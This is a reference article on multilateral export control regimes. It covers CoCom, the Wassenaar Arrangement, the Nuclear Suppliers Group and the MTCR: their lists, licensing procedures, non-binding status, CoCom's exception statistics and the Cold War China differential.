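# Multilateral export control regimes: CoCom, the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime

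## What multilateral export controls are and who runs them

Multilateral export controls are limits on foreign sales of weapons and sensitive technology that several supplier states agree on and each enforces through its own laws. A group of states with such an agreement is called an export control regime. Its members write a common list of items and common guidelines for judging sales, while each government handles its own licensing, customs checks and prosecutions.

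The United States and its West European allies set up the first of these groups, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom closed in 1994. Three later groups still operate: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and industrial technology with military uses. A fourth, the Australia Group, covers chemical and biological items. Governments have recently applied export controls to AI as well. They license exports of advanced chips and have debated doing the same for model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained AI model.

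### Terms

Most of the difficulty comes from dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. A lathe that turns shafts for water pumps can also turn parts for a missile engine. In export controls, "technology" means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as the drawings for the lathe, but not the lathe itself.

A control list is the agreed list of items whose export needs a licence, which is a government's permission to export. The list defines each item by technical parameters, not by brand or purpose. Under the EU list that took effect on 20 November 2026, a rechargeable battery cell needs a licence if it stores more than 500 watt-hours per kilogram. The old threshold was 350, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). A licence can cover one shipment to one buyer, or it can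 be a standing permission for a whole class of sales, like the EU authorisation that lets exporters send many listed items to Japan or the United States without applying each time.

The end user is whoever will finally operate the item, which may not be the firm that pays for it. For example, a trading company can order a lathe for a shipyard. Diversion means passing an exported item to a user, or putting it to a use, that the licence did not allow, as when the shipyard sends the lathe to an arms factory. Foreign availability means that suppliers outside the controls offer a comparable item. If a toolmaker in a non-member state sells an equally precise lathe, refusing a licence loses the exporter an order but does little to hinder the buyer.

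A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the government has told them, that it is meant for a forbidden end use. For example, an ordinary vacuum pump needs a licence if the exporter learns that a missile programme is buying it.

### The four regimes compared

| Regime | Founded | Members | What it controls | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949, working from 1950; ended 31 March 1994 | None now; 17 at the end | Arms, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods | Communist states |
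| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 (May 2026) | Nuclear material and equipment, and related dual-use items | No named country; strictest for states without full international nuclear inspections |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 (October 2025) | Rockets and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, with their parts and technology | No named country; the same guidelines apply to sales between members |
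| Wassenaar Arrangement | Agreed 1995, working from 1996 | 42 (October 2026) | Conventional arms and dual-use goods and technology | No named country |

The NSG figure comes from a presentation the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) gave at the United Nations in New York, and the Wassenaar figure comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page. The MTCR lists when each member joined, and the most recent was India in 2016.

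CoCom's members had roughly the same adversary, which was outside the group, and that has not been true of any regime since. The members were the NATO states of the time except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, from the Washington non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes CoCom's targets simply as communist states. By contrast, the Soviet Union was one of the seven governments at the London meetings that began the NSG in 1975. Russia joined the MTCR in 1995 and was a founding member of Wassenaar, whose members state that it is "not directed against any state or group of states". China appears on neither the Wassenaar nor the MTCR membership list. India is on both but remains outside the NSG.

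The burden of export controls can still fall unevenly when they name no country. According to the NSG's account of itself, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), almost all licence refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes that international inspectors do not cover. The account comes from the suppliers and gives no numbers, so it is better evidence of whom they mean to refuse than of how often they refuse them.

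### One sale, from application to decision

Suppose a British toolmaker receives an order for a computer-controlled lathe from a trading company in a country that belongs to none of the regimes. The company says the lathe is for a local maker of irrigation pumps.

The toolmaker first has to find out whether the lathe is on the British control list. Entry 2B001 covers sufficiently precise turning machines with at least two axes that can move in coordination to cut a curved contour. Precision is measured by "unidirectional positioning repeatability", which is how closely the machine returns to the same point when it approaches from the same direction each time. A machine meets the threshold if this is 0.9 micrometres or less on an axis with less than a metre of travel. Instead of testing every lathe it sells, the toolmaker can measure five machines of the model by an international standard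 and declare the average for the whole model. The entry excludes machines that can make only certain products, such as crankshafts, engraved jewellery and dental prostheses.

This is the first point at which a regime affects the sale, and probably the most important. British officials took the 0.9 micrometre figure from the Wassenaar list, which the member governments' experts negotiate. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) prints a code letter under each entry that comes from a regime: W for Wassenaar, M for the MTCR, and N and T for the two NSG lists.

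Governments update their national control lists at different times. The NSG publishes agreed changes every year, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear sites, publishes them officially only every three years, and each government chooses which publication date to follow. In its guide to the Canadian list, Global Affairs Canada identifies the edition of each regime's list it has adopted; one version of the guide used Wassenaar's from December 2023 and the NSG's from August 2023. An exporter in one member state can therefore need a licence for something that a competitor in another can still ship without one, at least for a while.

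If the lathe is a coarser machine that no entry covers, the toolmaker can normally ship it without a licence. But under a catch-all control, the toolmaker must apply for one if it has learned that the "pump maker" supplies a missile programme. MTCR members agreed in 2003 that all of them must have catch-all controls, and the NSG added a similar clause to its guidelines in 2004.

If the lathe does meet the 0.9 micrometre test, the toolmaker applies to the British licensing office with the machine's specifications, the end user's name and a statement of what the lathe is for. To judge whether the application is credible, officials consider whether the pump maker exists, whether making irrigation pumps requires sub-micrometre repeatability, and whether the trading company has diverted goods before.

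The third point of contact is a check on whether another member has already refused the sale. A member that refuses a licence for a listed item sends the others a denial notification. Since 1992, NSG members have undertaken to consult the refusing member before approving a dual-use sale that it has turned down, and the MTCR has a similar rule. These rules are meant to prevent undercuts, in which one member sells essentially the same item that another has refused to sell. If Germany refused to license this kind of lathe for this customer last spring, London has to consult Berlin before approving the sale, but it can still grant the licence if Berlin objects.

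In the three current regimes, each national government decides whether to license an export. The NSG does not rule on licence applications as a group and, according to the MTCR's page on export controls, neither does the MTCR. Wassenaar leaves each decision to the "sole responsibility" of the member concerned. Under CoCom, however, a member that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed the consent of all the others.

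The regime's last involvement is the reporting that follows the decision. If the British government refuses the sale, it notifies the other members. If it approves, the sale may appear in one of the reports that Wassenaar members exchange every six months on transfers of certain dual-use goods to countries outside the group. No regime sends anyone to the pump factory to check that the lathe is there. If anyone does check, it will be British officials or the toolmaker's own service engineers.

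### Promises and treaties

Wassenaar, the NSG and the MTCR all rest on political commitments rather than treaties. A treaty binds a state in international law, so a breach gives the other parties a legal claim against it. A political commitment is a promise between governments that is not legally binding, so a government that breaks one may lose the trust of the others and perhaps their cooperation, but it does not violate international law.

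Nuclear trade is subject to both a binding treaty and non-binding understandings among suppliers. Article III.2 of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids each party to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under IAEA safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared", and suppliers who read the phrase narrowly would have taken business from those who read it broadly. From 1971 to 1974, fifteen states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on a reading. The group, which became known as the Zangger Committee, decided that its decisions would not be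 legally binding. According to the committee's own history, also in the NPT Briefing Book, the resulting understandings have no status in international law.

The NSG's guidelines cover more goods than the NPT, but they are political commitments and not legally binding. An NPT party that exports reactor equipment without safeguards breaks the treaty, while one that exports a precise lathe to a doubtful buyer against the NSG's dual-use guidelines has usually broken only a political commitment. Even the MTCR's strictest rule, an absolute ban on exporting factories for the largest class of rockets and drones, is voluntary. By contrast, the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers conventional weapons exports, is legally binding and had 118 member countries in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (2026).

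Once Parliament or a minister has put a regime's list into British law, a toolmaker who exports the lathe without a licence commits an offence, whatever the Wassenaar Arrangement's standing in international law. Only governments have leeway, because they can read a guideline generously or adopt a list change late. They do have a legally binding duty under UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state to have effective domestic controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution does not require them to adopt any regime's list, although the MTCR recommends its own as a way to meet the duty.

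The regimes therefore have no police, court or inspectors. A court would need law to apply, and the members chose not to make any. Inspectors would need access to other governments' licence files and to the business secrets of competing firms, which governments have been unwilling to give. The MTCR has no provisions for compliance or verification; when one member doubts another's conduct, the two discuss it between themselves. It has no secretariat either, and the French foreign ministry circulates its papers. Wassenaar has a small office in Vienna, and CoCom had only about 30 staff in an annex of the US embassy in Paris. The NSG comes closest to having inspectors, because its members export the items on its trigger list (specifically nuclear goods, whose export "triggers" safeguards) only to places where the IAEA can check on the nuclear material. Those inspectors work for the IAEA, however,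 and they check the nuclear material in the buyer's country, not the seller's licensing decisions.

Governments rely on promises rather than a treaty partly because promises are quicker to change. Members can revise a list at an annual meeting with no treaty amendment to ratify, and the NSG adopted 54 changes in a single review completed in 2013. Some suppliers that would have refused a treaty were also willing to join an informal arrangement. The meetings that produced the first NSG guidelines, between 1975 and 1978, included states that had not joined the NPT. If the guidelines had left those states out, buyers could have turned to them instead.

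The drawback is that members cannot compel a government that delays. They cannot outvote it either, because under the consensus rule a decision passes only if no member objects. Russia has used this rule to block several additions to the Wassenaar list, according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's (SIPRI) survey of 2025. A growing number of states have responded by writing the blocked items into their own law. The EU did so in 2025 with quantum computers and very powerful chips, and in 2026 it added another range of chips for data centres.

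## How CoCom made its lists and ruled on exceptions

The United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg founded CoCom in November 1949. They negotiated in secret and reached a "gentlemen's agreement", probably never written down, to follow whatever rules the group adopted unanimously. The committee began work on 1 January 1950. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953, and Spain and Australia in the 1980s.

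Much of the public evidence on how CoCom worked dates from 1978 and 1979, when Congress was preparing to rewrite American export law. The fullest account is *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical subjects. OTA staff interviewed officials and businessmen in West Germany, France and Japan. West German officials told them that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because the French would not acknowledge it publicly and parliaments would have to debate the embargo openly.

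The members also kept the control list secret, but several published nearly identical national lists. The American list marked the items that the United States controlled alone, so a reader could exclude those and see roughly what CoCom controlled.

The founders planned for ministers, or their personal representatives, to set policy in the Consultative Group and for CoCom to carry it out. The group soon stopped meeting, which left the whole system to mid-level diplomats and technical specialists, who sat in continuous session in Paris.

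### Three lists, and three grades of control

CoCom had a munitions list for military items, an atomic energy list for reactors and sources of fissionable material, and an industrial list for dual-use goods such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. Members rarely argued about weapons or reactors. Nearly all the committee's work concerned the industrial list, which had three grades:

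- International List I was the embargo. A member could sell these items to a communist country only if every other member agreed.
- International List II set quotas, by value or by number of units. A member needed the others' consent only to exceed them.
- International List III was for surveillance. A member could sell the goods but had to keep watch on how the buyer used them, and report the sale to CoCom.

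OTA described all three grades as if they were still in use in 1979, but the quotas had probably ended two decades earlier. In 1958 Time's *Cutting the List* reported that CoCom had lifted all controls on quantities. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, which summarised the system in the early 1980s, mentioned only one industrial list, List I.

The embargo list grew quickly and then shrank. Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated its length from published national lists and private interviews, and OTA reprinted their figures. They estimated that it had 86 items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. After the fighting stopped, the members cut the list from 265 items to 170 between March and August 1954. It had risen to 181 by March 1958, when the members cut it to 118 in another review. It then rose to 161 in 1965 and declined slowly to 149 in March 1976.

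The 1958 cut followed five months of argument. Time listed some of the goods it freed: civil aircraft, all kinds of trucks, tankers slower than 18 knots, industrial diamonds, oil refinery equipment, and all turbines and diesel engines. Until then the embargo had covered these ordinary products of heavy industry, which illustrates its breadth better than the number of items on the list does.

The count is a crude measure because an "item" is a category, and some categories covered far more trade than others. The General Accounting Office's *Export Controls* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors, mentions one item that accounted for about half of all export control cases. The auditors did not name it, but it was almost certainly computers. Its definition embargoed nearly everything and then released some machines through a series of notes. Rewording one note could therefore matter more to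 exporters than deleting several minor items. (The auditors counted 105 items in all, against OTA's 149 for 1976, probably because they left out munitions and atomic energy.)

### A list review, step by step

Members reviewed the whole list every three or four years. They had agreed to control goods used mainly to develop, make or operate arms, goods from which a buyer could extract militarily significant technology, and goods of military significance that the communist states lacked. President Carter described these criteria in a report that the House Committee on International Relations printed in *Export Administration Act* (1978).

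The review of 1978–79 shows the procedure:

1. By 2 June 1978, four months before talks opened, each government submitted proposals to add, delete or redefine items.
2. By 18 August, any government could answer with a counterproposal, but only on items that someone had already raised.
3. Negotiations opened in Paris on 2 October and were due to last ten months, in two rounds. After the first, the members circulated a draft of the changes they had agreed. To reopen an item at that stage, at least two countries had to submit a revision together.
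4. The new list would take effect 60 days after the review ended.

One rule favoured exporters. If an item had been in commercial use in the West for five years, a proposal to free it from control passed automatically unless another member filed a counterproposal, which sent the proposal back into negotiations.

Any other item stayed on the list if no government proposed a change. Governments made initial proposals on 82 of the 105 industrial items and none on the other 23. The General Accounting Office traced what happened to one of the 23. An American technical group recommended deleting it on 2 May 1978, because it had few uses and some communist countries could already make it. Officials had a draft proposal ready ten days later, but the State Department did not have time to review and finish it before the June deadline. No other government proposed a change either, so the item would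 probably remain under embargo until the next review.

The American technical groups were late partly because their members did this work on top of their usual jobs, with no separate budget. The agencies also disagreed with one another, and only one American proposal had every agency's agreement when it went to Paris. The proposal on the item that accounted for half of all cases arrived 24 days late.

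Most reviews changed little once the cuts of the 1950s were over. In one annual review of a list of about 120 items, the members deleted five and added five that the American delegation had proposed, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. They placed one more under surveillance, redefined or left unchanged another 44, and could not agree on five electronics items.

CoCom's members had to agree unanimously to remove an item from the lists, just as they did to add one. In *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987), a National Academies panel accepted unanimity for new controls but thought that a single member should not be able to keep an old control in place after the others had stopped believing in it. Lewis (1990), in *COCOM*, wrote that governments that saw no need for a control tended to enforce it laxly.

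### An exception request for a computer

Suppose that in 1977 a West German manufacturer receives an order from the Polish railways for a computer to schedule freight trains. The computer is on List I, so the firm needs an exception, which is permission for one sale of an embargoed item.

The firm applies to its own government. If Bonn supports the sale, it submits a request to CoCom describing the machine, the buyer and the intended use. The other 14 governments study the request, and their delegates take it up at the weekly Paris meeting on exceptions. The rules call for a decision 18 days after submission. If a member is not ready, the request automatically returns to the agenda two weeks later. After that, members can postpone it a week at a time for as long as Bonn is willing to wait.

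Most delegates could decide such a request themselves, but the American delegate could not. The State Department sent each request to a working group of officials from State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, with the CIA advising. If the group disagreed, the request went up to deputy assistant secretaries and then assistant secretaries.

Members all asked whether the risk of diversion to a significant military use was minimal. If the Polish railways wanted a computer to schedule trains, members would ask whether the railways did any work for the army and whether the job required such a powerful machine. When a computer had capacity to spare, a common solution was to substitute a slower one. Members could also make approval conditional on visits to check that the machine was still in the railway office. In one sale described in Carter's report, the buyer's country never allowed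 the promised visit, and Washington told the exporting government that it would not approve a similar request again.

The American procedure could rarely meet the 18-day limit, and some officials involved did not know that the limit existed. In the first half of 1977, the United States decided only 41 of 202 requests by the first date for discussion and another 31 within the two-week extension. The United States was not always to blame, since in five of the longest delays that the General Accounting Office examined, the original request lacked necessary data and the requesting country took between 85 and 266 days to supply them. Some American officials suspected that other members were leaving Washington to do the detailed checking and take the blame for the delay.

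### How often CoCom refused

CoCom approved almost everything it decided. These are OTA's figures:

| Year | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | Total | American requests in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 | 1,380 | 567 |
| 1975 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 | 1,798 | 798 |
| 1976 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 | 1,057 | 457 |
| 1977 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 | 1,087 | 419 |

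The total for 1975 may be too high. Carter's report gives 1,276 new requests for that year, and adding the 109 left over from 1974 makes only 1,385. But the two sources give the same numbers for the requests CoCom approved and refused in 1977.

The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused in 1977. It blocked a $5.6 million sale to the Soviet Union of equipment and technology for making power transistors, and the sale to Romania of know-how and machinery for an advanced type of integrated circuit. It also stopped a $1.7 million computer system bound for the Soviet Union because the end users did significant strategic work for the armed forces. Four other objections were to sales of nickel powder to Eastern Europe, in quantities that American officials thought too easy to divert. Most of the rest were to small sales of advanced circuits, test equipment and computer accessories.

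The United States also requested the most exceptions, making about two-fifths of the requests in each of these years, which officials tended to round up to "almost half". OTA attributed this to American firms leading the world in computers and sometimes being the only suppliers; computers made up more than half of approved exceptions by value. But the United States was also the strictest judge of other countries' sales, and its allies noticed that it requested more exceptions than anyone else.

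CoCom refused no American requests in any of the four years. This probably looks worse than it was, because Washington screened its exporters' requests before sending any to Paris, and those it rejected do not appear in CoCom's figures. Carter's report describes an American firm that could not get a licence for fairly modest equipment because the buyer was an institute doing strategic research.

For the same reason, the refusal rate understates how much the embargo stopped. In 1977 CoCom approved 96 per cent of the requests it decided, but members had already revised many of them to meet objections, and exporters presumably did not apply for the sales least likely to pass. The approved sales were small in any case, at $214 million in 1977, and in the 1970s exceptions made up less than 1 per cent of members' exports to the embargoed countries.

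CoCom let members ship some embargoed goods without a vote and notify the committee afterwards. These included spare parts, low-value goods and the less capable versions of listed items. One class of these shipments, known as administrative exceptions, was worth about $100 million a year. Members were supposed to report them monthly, but by 1979 the reports were on average 18 months overdue. The American government barely looked at the reports it received, according to the General Accounting Office.

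### What kept members in line

CoCom's decisions, like those of the later regimes, were not legally binding. In the early years, the obvious reason to obey them was American aid. The United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in 1949, when the region's imports from and exports to Eastern Europe totaled about $1.8 billion. Trade did not exceed aid until 1955, when trade was about $2.5 billion and aid was $2.0 billion. If anything, the comparison understates American leverage, because aid was largely a gift, while a dollar of exports earned only the profit on it.

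Congress turned this leverage into an explicit threat with the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, usually called the Battle Act. The act provided for ending military, economic and financial aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. That December, the US government sent the act's terms and a list of the goods to the 61 countries receiving American aid.

The United States never cut off anyone's aid under the act. The president could let aid continue by determining that stopping it would be "clearly detrimental to the security of the United States", and he could cite CoCom's approval of an exception for the sale as grounds. In the 1950s, then, the exceptions procedure was partly a way for Washington to avoid punishing its allies.

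OTA could not tell whether the threat of losing aid had worked or whether presidents had merely been unwilling to carry it out. It also pointed to a milder deterrent, which was that the State Department published the countries, goods and values behind every such determination, so a government that sold to the East could expect Congress to read about it. But the threat had clear limits by 1957, when one member independently relaxed its controls on a communist country while American aid was still substantial, and the others felt they had to follow. Congress repealed the Battle Act in 1979, according to a paper from the National Academies.

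Re-export licensing gave the United States a more lasting influence over other members' exports. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* explains that the United States claimed legal authority over American-made goods and technology even after they had left the country. A West German manufacturer whose computer contained controlled American circuits therefore needed a re-export licence from the US Commerce Department as well as permission from Bonn and CoCom. No other member had such a rule. More than a quarter of the requests that other members submitted in 1977 involved American equipment or technology.

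Allied governments resented this as an insult to their own controls and a source of delay. In a sample of 76 requests, the General Accounting Office found that those needing an American re-export licence took an average of 189 days, against 57 for the others. These averages overstate the usual delay because the auditors deliberately included every refusal and withdrawal from the second half of 1977 but only a fifth of the ordinary approvals. Among requests that members both submitted and approved in 1977, the difference was about eight days, 37 against 29. Even so, the licences gave firms a reason to avoid American components, and firms had begun to look for substitutes. This threatened to weaken the power that the licences gave Washington over its allies, which depended on their use of American parts.

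American aid and American parts do not fully explain why CoCom survived. Aid had long since dwindled by the late 1970s, yet the officials OTA interviewed in Bonn, Paris and Tokyo mostly wanted to keep the committee. They agreed that nobody should sell arms to the Soviet Union. The CoCom list also gave a Japanese government under pressure from Moscow or Beijing to sell sensitive machinery a way to refuse without giving offence. Many West German businessmen and officials thought firms helped to police the rules by watching for illicit sales by their competitors. OTA warned that its interviews were impressionistic and not a proper sample, but people in different countries gave much the same answers.

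### Ways round a refusal

A government whose request CoCom refused in Paris could still approve the sale by declaring a "national interest exception". Members did this only about 12 times in CoCom's first 30 years, according to a State Department official whom OTA considered well informed. The number was low partly because governments had less conspicuous ways to make a sale, though it may also reflect restraint.

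The simplest way around CoCom's controls was not to submit the case. A French official told OTA, "When the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter." When Britain first proposed to sell Harrier jump jets to China, it took the matter up directly with other governments at the highest political level. In less prominent cases, a government could decide that the item fell just outside the list's definition and needed no exception. Definitions were complicated, translations varied, and CoCom had no one to check. It relied on exporters to report their sales to governments and on governments to report them to the committee. The CIA considered this perhaps CoCom's greatest limitation, and said that dishonest businessmen exploited it more often than governments did.

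Refusals by a single government caused different problems. In July 1978 President Carter denied the American firm Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet state news agency. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but the contract eventually went to a French firm. The denial had bound only American companies, so Sperry-Univac lost the order while TASS could still buy a computer elsewhere. The two decisions bewildered West German officials, who also complained that American licensing in general seemed to depend on the current state of human rights in the Soviet Union. The French criticised the denial too, even though a French company had gained by it.

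Washington could sometimes prevent this by asking its allies not to take the business. In the case of the strategic research institute, it consulted the governments of other possible suppliers and was then reasonably confident that their firms would not make the sale instead. But CoCom had no general rule that when the United States refused a sale the common list did not require it to refuse, other members had to refuse it too. Later regimes use denial notifications to address a version of this problem.

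The United States and its European allies suspected each other of using CoCom for commercial advantage. Europeans thought the United States delayed their requests so that American firms could catch up. A West German plan to build a nuclear power station at Kaliningrad fed these suspicions. The United States and Britain objected in CoCom in January 1975, citing the lack of international inspections in the Soviet Union, and West Germany announced in March 1976 that the project would not go ahead. The official reason was a dispute over supplying electricity to West Berlin, but many people blamed the American objections. Some thought the United States had objected to protect Westinghouse, which was competing with the West German builder for reactor orders. OTA found no way to settle the question and said that such charges might be entirely unfounded.

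On its visits to Europe and Asia in the 1980s, the National Academies panel, which was American, looked for evidence that the United States had used the exceptions process for unfair commercial advantage and found none. It also identified a problem that could make honest objections look suspicious. Smaller members had few technical experts of their own, so they asked industry advisers to assess other countries' requests. This gave firms information about their competitors' sales, even with the most sensitive details removed.

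After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for embargoed exports to the Soviet Union. Members kept requesting exceptions for other destinations, increasingly China, and agreed in 1985 to handle requests for China faster. They also ended a ten-year dispute over computers by taking the less powerful models off the list, so those models could be sold without an exception.

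## Different rules for different destinations: the China differential

For more than half of CoCom's existence, its members had different rules for China and the Soviet bloc. In the 1950s they sold goods to Moscow that they refused to sell to China, but by the 1980s China could buy computers from them that Moscow could not. Officials called the gap between the two sets of rules the "China differential".

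### The Korean War and the longer list

CoCom's members had added China to the embargo by June 1950, according to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*. After Chinese troops entered the Korean War later that year, the United States embargoed all its trade with China.

American officials wanted their allies to be stricter on China too, and thought a separate organisation would help. In 1952 they proposed a Far East CoCom with its own ministerial group, according to State Department records. The United States, Britain, France, Canada and Japan met in Washington that summer. Young reported in *Brief Résumé of the Five Country Meeting on Export Security Controls* that Britain, France and Canada refused a separate body and accepted only a China Committee, soon known as ChinCom, within the CoCom system. Britain had warned beforehand that no country could keep its controls stricter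 than the general level for long, because it would lose trade to another member and the communist states would still get the goods.

The American delegation then pressed Japan to accept stricter controls on its own. The Japanese negotiator protested at this condition for CoCom membership, but he gave in at two in the morning. In a secret agreement on 5 September, Japan agreed to embargo everything on any international list or the American security lists, as well as some further items. Acheson (1952), in *The Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, told American embassies that only the United States, Nationalist China, Canada and South Korea had stricter controls on trade with China.

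ChinCom's members drew up a China Special List of goods that they would not sell to China or North Korea. A draft in CIA files shows that the embargo also covered everything on CoCom's three International Lists. Members could sell List III items to the Soviet Union under surveillance, but they needed an exception to sell them to China.

### Why Britain and Japan wanted one list

By 1956 Britain wanted to abolish the differential within a year. Japan also wanted to abolish it eventually, but would accept large cuts. In October 1955 it asked the United States to consider releasing 111 items, and the following February it asked for about 130. It especially wanted to sell wooden fishing boats and vehicle parts.

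The strongest argument against the China differential was that China could get the restricted goods through the Soviet bloc. The British government thought it "farcical" to bar exports to China of goods that could go to Russia, according to The Press' *Trade with China* (1957).

American officials largely agreed about the facts. In a footnote to a secret negotiating paper, *Summary Report and Recommendations* (1956, CIA copy), several departments acknowledged that China could get nearly all the items under differential controls from elsewhere in the bloc or by transshipment from the West. They identified 37 items whose continued control was most likely to hurt China's industrial growth, and most of the departments were prepared to relax controls on 73 others.

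The paper describes two ways that trade with Eastern Europe weakened the controls on China. One was ordinary diversion, in which an East European buyer sent a Western machine on to China. In the other, an East European country sent China a machine it had made itself and bought a Western one to replace it. End-user checks could not catch this substitution, because the Western machine stayed where the licence said it would. The only remedy was to tighten the looser rules on sales to Eastern Europe to protect the stricter rules on China. The Commerce, Defense and Treasury departments wanted CoCom to do this, while the State Department wanted members only to consider possible measures.

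The American case for the differential was that it made the goods more expensive, even if China could still get them. One test in the CIA's review of the listed items, *Individual Items on Chincom Differential Trade Control Lists*, was whether getting round the control imposed a significant economic cost. American officials also worried that concessions would damage US prestige in Asia and anger Congress. They thought the controls probably strained relations between China and the Soviet Union. Time reported in 1958 that critics thought the embargo was making China more dependent on the Soviet Union. Both views may have been right, since China could have depended on the Soviet Union and resented it.

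The officials also argued that the allies had little to gain from abolition, which they expected to raise Japan's total exports by about 3 per cent and to make no significant difference to any other country's. They attributed the pressure from allies mainly to domestic politics. But if abolition would increase Western sales so little, the differential could not have been denying China much beyond the savings from buying directly.

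Rubber was an especially difficult case. Britain wanted it freed from controls to help Malaya, which it then ruled. Ceylon was already selling rubber to China, which was reportedly re-exporting a substantial part of it. The officials concluded that a quota would have no practical use and recommended only monitoring the trade.

### Britain's break in May 1957

The British were reducing the controls in practice before they did so formally. Under the exceptions procedure, a member could sell goods on the China Special List and had only to notify the others afterwards, and governments used this freely in the second half of 1956. CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) reports that exceptions reached $79 million that year, equal to about two-fifths of ChinCom members' recorded sales to China.

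In April 1957 the United States offered to shorten the list if its allies would tighten the exceptions procedure. It would keep its own total embargo in any case, according to *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban* (The Press, 1957). On 7 May France proposed phasing out the differential within six months to a year. Two weeks later a small group of delegates proposed a compromise, which the United States and most other members supported. Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it, and Japan and Canada reserved their positions.

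On 30 May the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that Britain would "adopt the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc". Goods embargoed for both would stay embargoed. Britain would free the others or move them to the quota or surveillance list, as it did for the Soviet bloc. Lloyd did not yet know what the other members would do, but he expected most of them to follow (Hansard, 1957). Most did, and the first differential ended that year.

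The CIA's estimate of what abolition would be worth to China is dated 17 June, less than three weeks after Lloyd's statement. It gives separate figures for changes that governments might or might not make together:

| Change | Estimated gain to China per year |
|---|---|
| ChinCom members other than the United States apply only their Soviet-bloc controls | $35 million |
| They also let their ships carry refined oil products to China | $30 million |
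| The United States reduces its own embargo to the Soviet-bloc level | $75 million |
| China responds by lifting its restrictions on trade with Japan | $50 million |

The total of $190 million was nearly half of China's $408 million in recorded imports from non-communist countries in 1956. But the differential list itself accounted for only $35 million, or about 9 per cent of those imports. China would save this money on overland transport, premiums for clandestine purchases, and the higher price it paid for rubber from countries outside ChinCom. The CIA did not expect abolition to give China much that it could not already get by transshipment. By this estimate, which the CIA made before anyone knew how far controls would fall, the differential worked more like a tax on China's imports than an embargo.

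Even the American embargo did not deprive China of many goods, because other countries made almost everything the United States did. It mainly closed the American market to Chinese exports such as handicrafts and raw materials.

### The second differential

ChinCom formally outlasted the differential it had administered. OTA's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* says the committee ceased to operate as a separate body in 1957. Gong's *Computers for China* (2025), a history based largely on Japanese, American, Chinese and British archives, reports that CoCom's members did not agree to abolish it until January 1972, after a Japanese proposal. They had scrapped the China Special List in 1958, so ChinCom probably had little or nothing to do for most of the intervening years.

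By 1972 the members had created another differential by simplifying the licensing of 42 items for the Soviet Union but not for China, to hinder China's nuclear weapons testing. Gong dates the change to 1969 in one place and 1968 in another. The members were arguing over the list in late 1968, so the new rules may have taken effect in 1969.

The argument that autumn was largely about computers. The American delegation opposed selling China any computer that fell within CoCom's definition, because computers could help it design more powerful warheads and more accurate missiles. Japan objected to tightening the rules for China. Britain proposed relaxing controls on computers that were not for weapons or space, which would have helped its own computer industry.

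The second differential covered even fairly simple computers. In 1972 a Japanese firm suggested that Prime Minister Tanaka take some to Beijing as gifts on his first visit. His government liked the idea but could not get CoCom's approval. By March 1975 the members had removed every item from the differential except computers. This last restriction had probably ended by 1979, when OTA wrote that the same CoCom controls applied to China and the Soviet Union.

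### How exceptions opened the market for computers

China wanted foreign computers for weather forecasting, railway design and, above all, finding oil. In October 1975 the CIA judged Chinese computers to be about ten years behind American ones. Governments could sell China more advanced computers as CoCom exceptions, but China would not accept the inspections that Washington wanted as a safeguard against military use.

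In September 1975 the United States refused to let the American firm Burroughs sell China a B-7700 computer. The machine could do many kinds of work, so American officials wanted strict on-site checks, which China would not accept. By then another large computer, the Cyber 172, was awaiting an American licence. The French subsidiary of Control Data, an American firm, had sold it to a Chinese state trading company for processing seismic data from offshore oil exploration, after competing with the firm's Canadian subsidiary for the $6.7 million contract.

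France pressed Washington to approve the Cyber 172. The Chinese importer would not supply a formal end-user statement, so American officials accepted a letter with most of the same information. They then set conditions on how the seismic centre could use the machine for its first three years, which the importer was unlikely to accept. Control Data instead offered to keep a technician at the site for 18 months, and possibly arrange visits afterwards. The importer agreed, provided that the technician's access to the computer was restricted. The United States approved the sale in October 1976 and withdrew its objection in CoCom. The Cyber 172 was far more powerful than any computer that capitalist firms had previously sold to China, but Control Data did not deliver it until September 1979.

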